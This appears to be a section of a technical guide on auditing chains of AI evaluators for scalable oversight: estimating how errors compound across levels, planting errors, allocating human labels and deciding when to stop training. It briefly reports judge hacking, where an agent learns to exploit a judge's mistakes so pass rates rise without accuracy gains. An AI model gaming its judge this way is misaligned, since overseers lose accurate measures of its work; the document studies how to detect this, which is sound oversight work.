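An auditor who has outside answers at several levels can estimate L and ε in the recursion e(k+1) = L·e(k) + ε. Suppose the error rates at three successive levels are 2%, 5% and 11%. The error grew by 3 points and then by 6, so L = 6/3 = 2. The new error is ε = 5 − 2 × 2 = 1 point, and the next level should have an error rate of 2 × 11 + 1 = 23%.

The fit looks perfect, but any three rates that differ will determine two unknowns exactly, so it doesn't confirm the model. The estimate is also very uncertain. With 500 labeled items per level, the standard error of the 5% figure is √(0.05 × 0.95/500), or about one percentage point. A change of one point in that figure has a large effect:

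| Measured rate at level 2 | L | ε | Predicted rate at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.5 | −3 points (impossible) | 35.5% |
| 5% | 2 | 1 point | 23% |
| 6% | 1.25 | 3.5 points | 17% |

The standard error of L is about 1.2 when the uncertainty at all three levels is included. Reducing it to 0.2 would take roughly 17,000 labels per level. The increase in errors from 2% to 11% is about six times its standard error, so errors did grow, but the data don't show why. Each level may be harder than the last, in which case the same rates could arise with L = 0.

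An auditor can separate these explanations by corrupting one level's output on purpose. Suppose the auditor randomly splits 1,000 level 2 cases in half. In one half, the level 1 outputs stay as they are, with 2% wrong. In the other, the auditor plants mistakes until 12% are wrong. If the level 2 error rate is 5% in the first half and 25% in the second, 10 extra percentage points of error at level 1 caused 20 at level 2, so L = 2. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.2, with fewer labels than before. Because voting and other checks can make L depend on the error rate, the auditor should try more than one amount of corruption.

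For a verdict that rests on a single report, L has a simple meaning. Let the judge be wrong with probability a when the report is right and b when it is wrong. If a share e of reports is wrong, the judge's error rate is

(1−e)a + eb = a + (b−a)e

so ε = a and L = b − a. A judge that errs 1% of the time with a correct report and 81% with a wrong one has L = 0.8. L can exceed 1 when a verdict depends on several reports, each of which can ruin it.

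This experiment can set an upper limit on L even when nobody knows the right verdicts. The auditor runs each case with the original reports and again with the corrupted ones. If corrupting 10% of the reports changes 6% of the verdicts, the error rate cannot have risen by more than 6 points, so L is at most about 0.6 for mistakes of that kind.

Engineers have long traced computing faults this way, and *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) describes the method as routine. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment on language models' own mistakes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They had models keep a running total over many turns and replaced the earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though each update was scored against the previous total. Larger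 models had the same weakness, while models that reason before answering did not. The experiment concerns one model's history, not a chain of evaluators, but its scoring rule is useful for a chain too. Scoring each level against the inputs it received measures ε, and scoring it against the truth measures the total error.

A test on finished models leaves out the effects of training, such as an agent learning to seek out the judge's mistakes. To measure those effects, the auditor would have to train the next agent twice, once with clean assistance and once with corrupted assistance, and repeat both runs to allow for chance. Such repetition is rare. Chen and colleagues reviewed 90 studies that described their own systems as recursively self-improving, and only 22% independently evaluated two or more runs of the whole loop.

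### Where to spend human labels

The estimate of L also indicates which level to label. In the example, the 11% error at level 3 consists of 8 points inherited from level 1 (2% doubled twice), 2 points from new errors at level 2 and 1 point from level 3 itself. Removing one point of error at level 1 therefore removes four at level 3. If L were 0.5, the same correction would remove only a quarter of a point, and correcting errors directly at level 3 would help more.

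The time each label takes also matters. In the experiment on book summaries, reading a passage took minutes and reading a whole book took hours. When L is above 1 and low-level labels are quick to collect, most corrections should go to the lowest level. The highest level still needs some labels, because the answers at the bottom can all be correct even if the division left something out.

Disputed cases are a good place to look for mistakes, but their error rate isn't representative of all cases. Suppose copies of a judge disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 cases, and the judge's verdict is wrong on 30% of those and 2% of the rest. An auditor who labels 300 disputed cases and 200 others will find about 94 errors, compared with about 24 in 500 random cases. The raw error rate in that sample is 19%, but weighting each group by its true share gives the correct 4.8%. Without the 200 undisputed cases,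 the auditor would miss every mistake that all the copies share.

A model's stated confidence can be a worse guide than disagreement. When Xu, Dahmani and colleagues used confidence to decide whether to take the model's answer or a person's, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The model was about as confident when wrong as when right, and it was wrong while the people were right on only 8.9% of questions. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), by contrast, a fact-checking model was more accurate when it was more confident, so its low-confidence cases were worth sending to people. A small random sample of labels can show which situation applies.

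Partial knowledge can reduce the number of ordinary labels needed. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines a few ordinary labels with many weaker ones that only rule out an answer. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones, chosen uniformly at random. A model's wrong answer will then match the excluded option a third of the time, so a model that picks the excluded option on 5% of questions is wrong on about 15%.

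### When to stop training

An auditor should set the limits before training starts. The table gives some results that would justify acting.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The judge's pass rate rises but accuracy on hidden answers does not | Stop training against this judge |
| The predicted error at the next level is too high at the upper end of L's interval | Do not add the level |
| Mistakes cluster in one kind of case | Relabel those cases at the lowest level where the mistake appears, then retrain |
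| The judge misses more planted errors than in the last round | Return to the earlier judge and check its newest training data |
| Monte Carlo returns fall well below the value estimates | Stop and look for actions or states missing from the data |

The first result can appear without a visible loss of accuracy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), one judge's acceptance of held-out answers rose from 57% to 91% with no detectable gain in accuracy. With 200 test problems, the standard error was about 3.5 points, so the test could have missed a small gain in accuracy, but not one of 34 points.

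Frequent checking creates false signals. Chen and colleagues calculate that if a loop tries 99 useless changes and keeps each one that beats the best score so far, it will accept about four of them, and the reported gain will average 2.5 times the noise in a single score. The labels used to decide when to stop, including those in RecurSE's stopping measure, therefore can't also be used to measure final accuracy.

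### Where the test cannot be run

Measuring Monte Carlo returns requires a simulator or permission to let the policy act. With only a fixed set of patient records, an auditor cannot find out what a new treatment policy would have achieved for the same patients. Real outcomes may also come too late or not at all, as with the transit plans. On questions of taste or values, experts may disagree because there is no single right answer.

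Sandwiching requires someone who knows the answer, so it works only on tasks that experts can still judge. Above that level, an auditor can plant errors and measure how many go undetected, but only errors that people have thought of. L measured at lower levels can serve as a forecast, but nobody can check the forecast against correct answers at the levels where people most need help.
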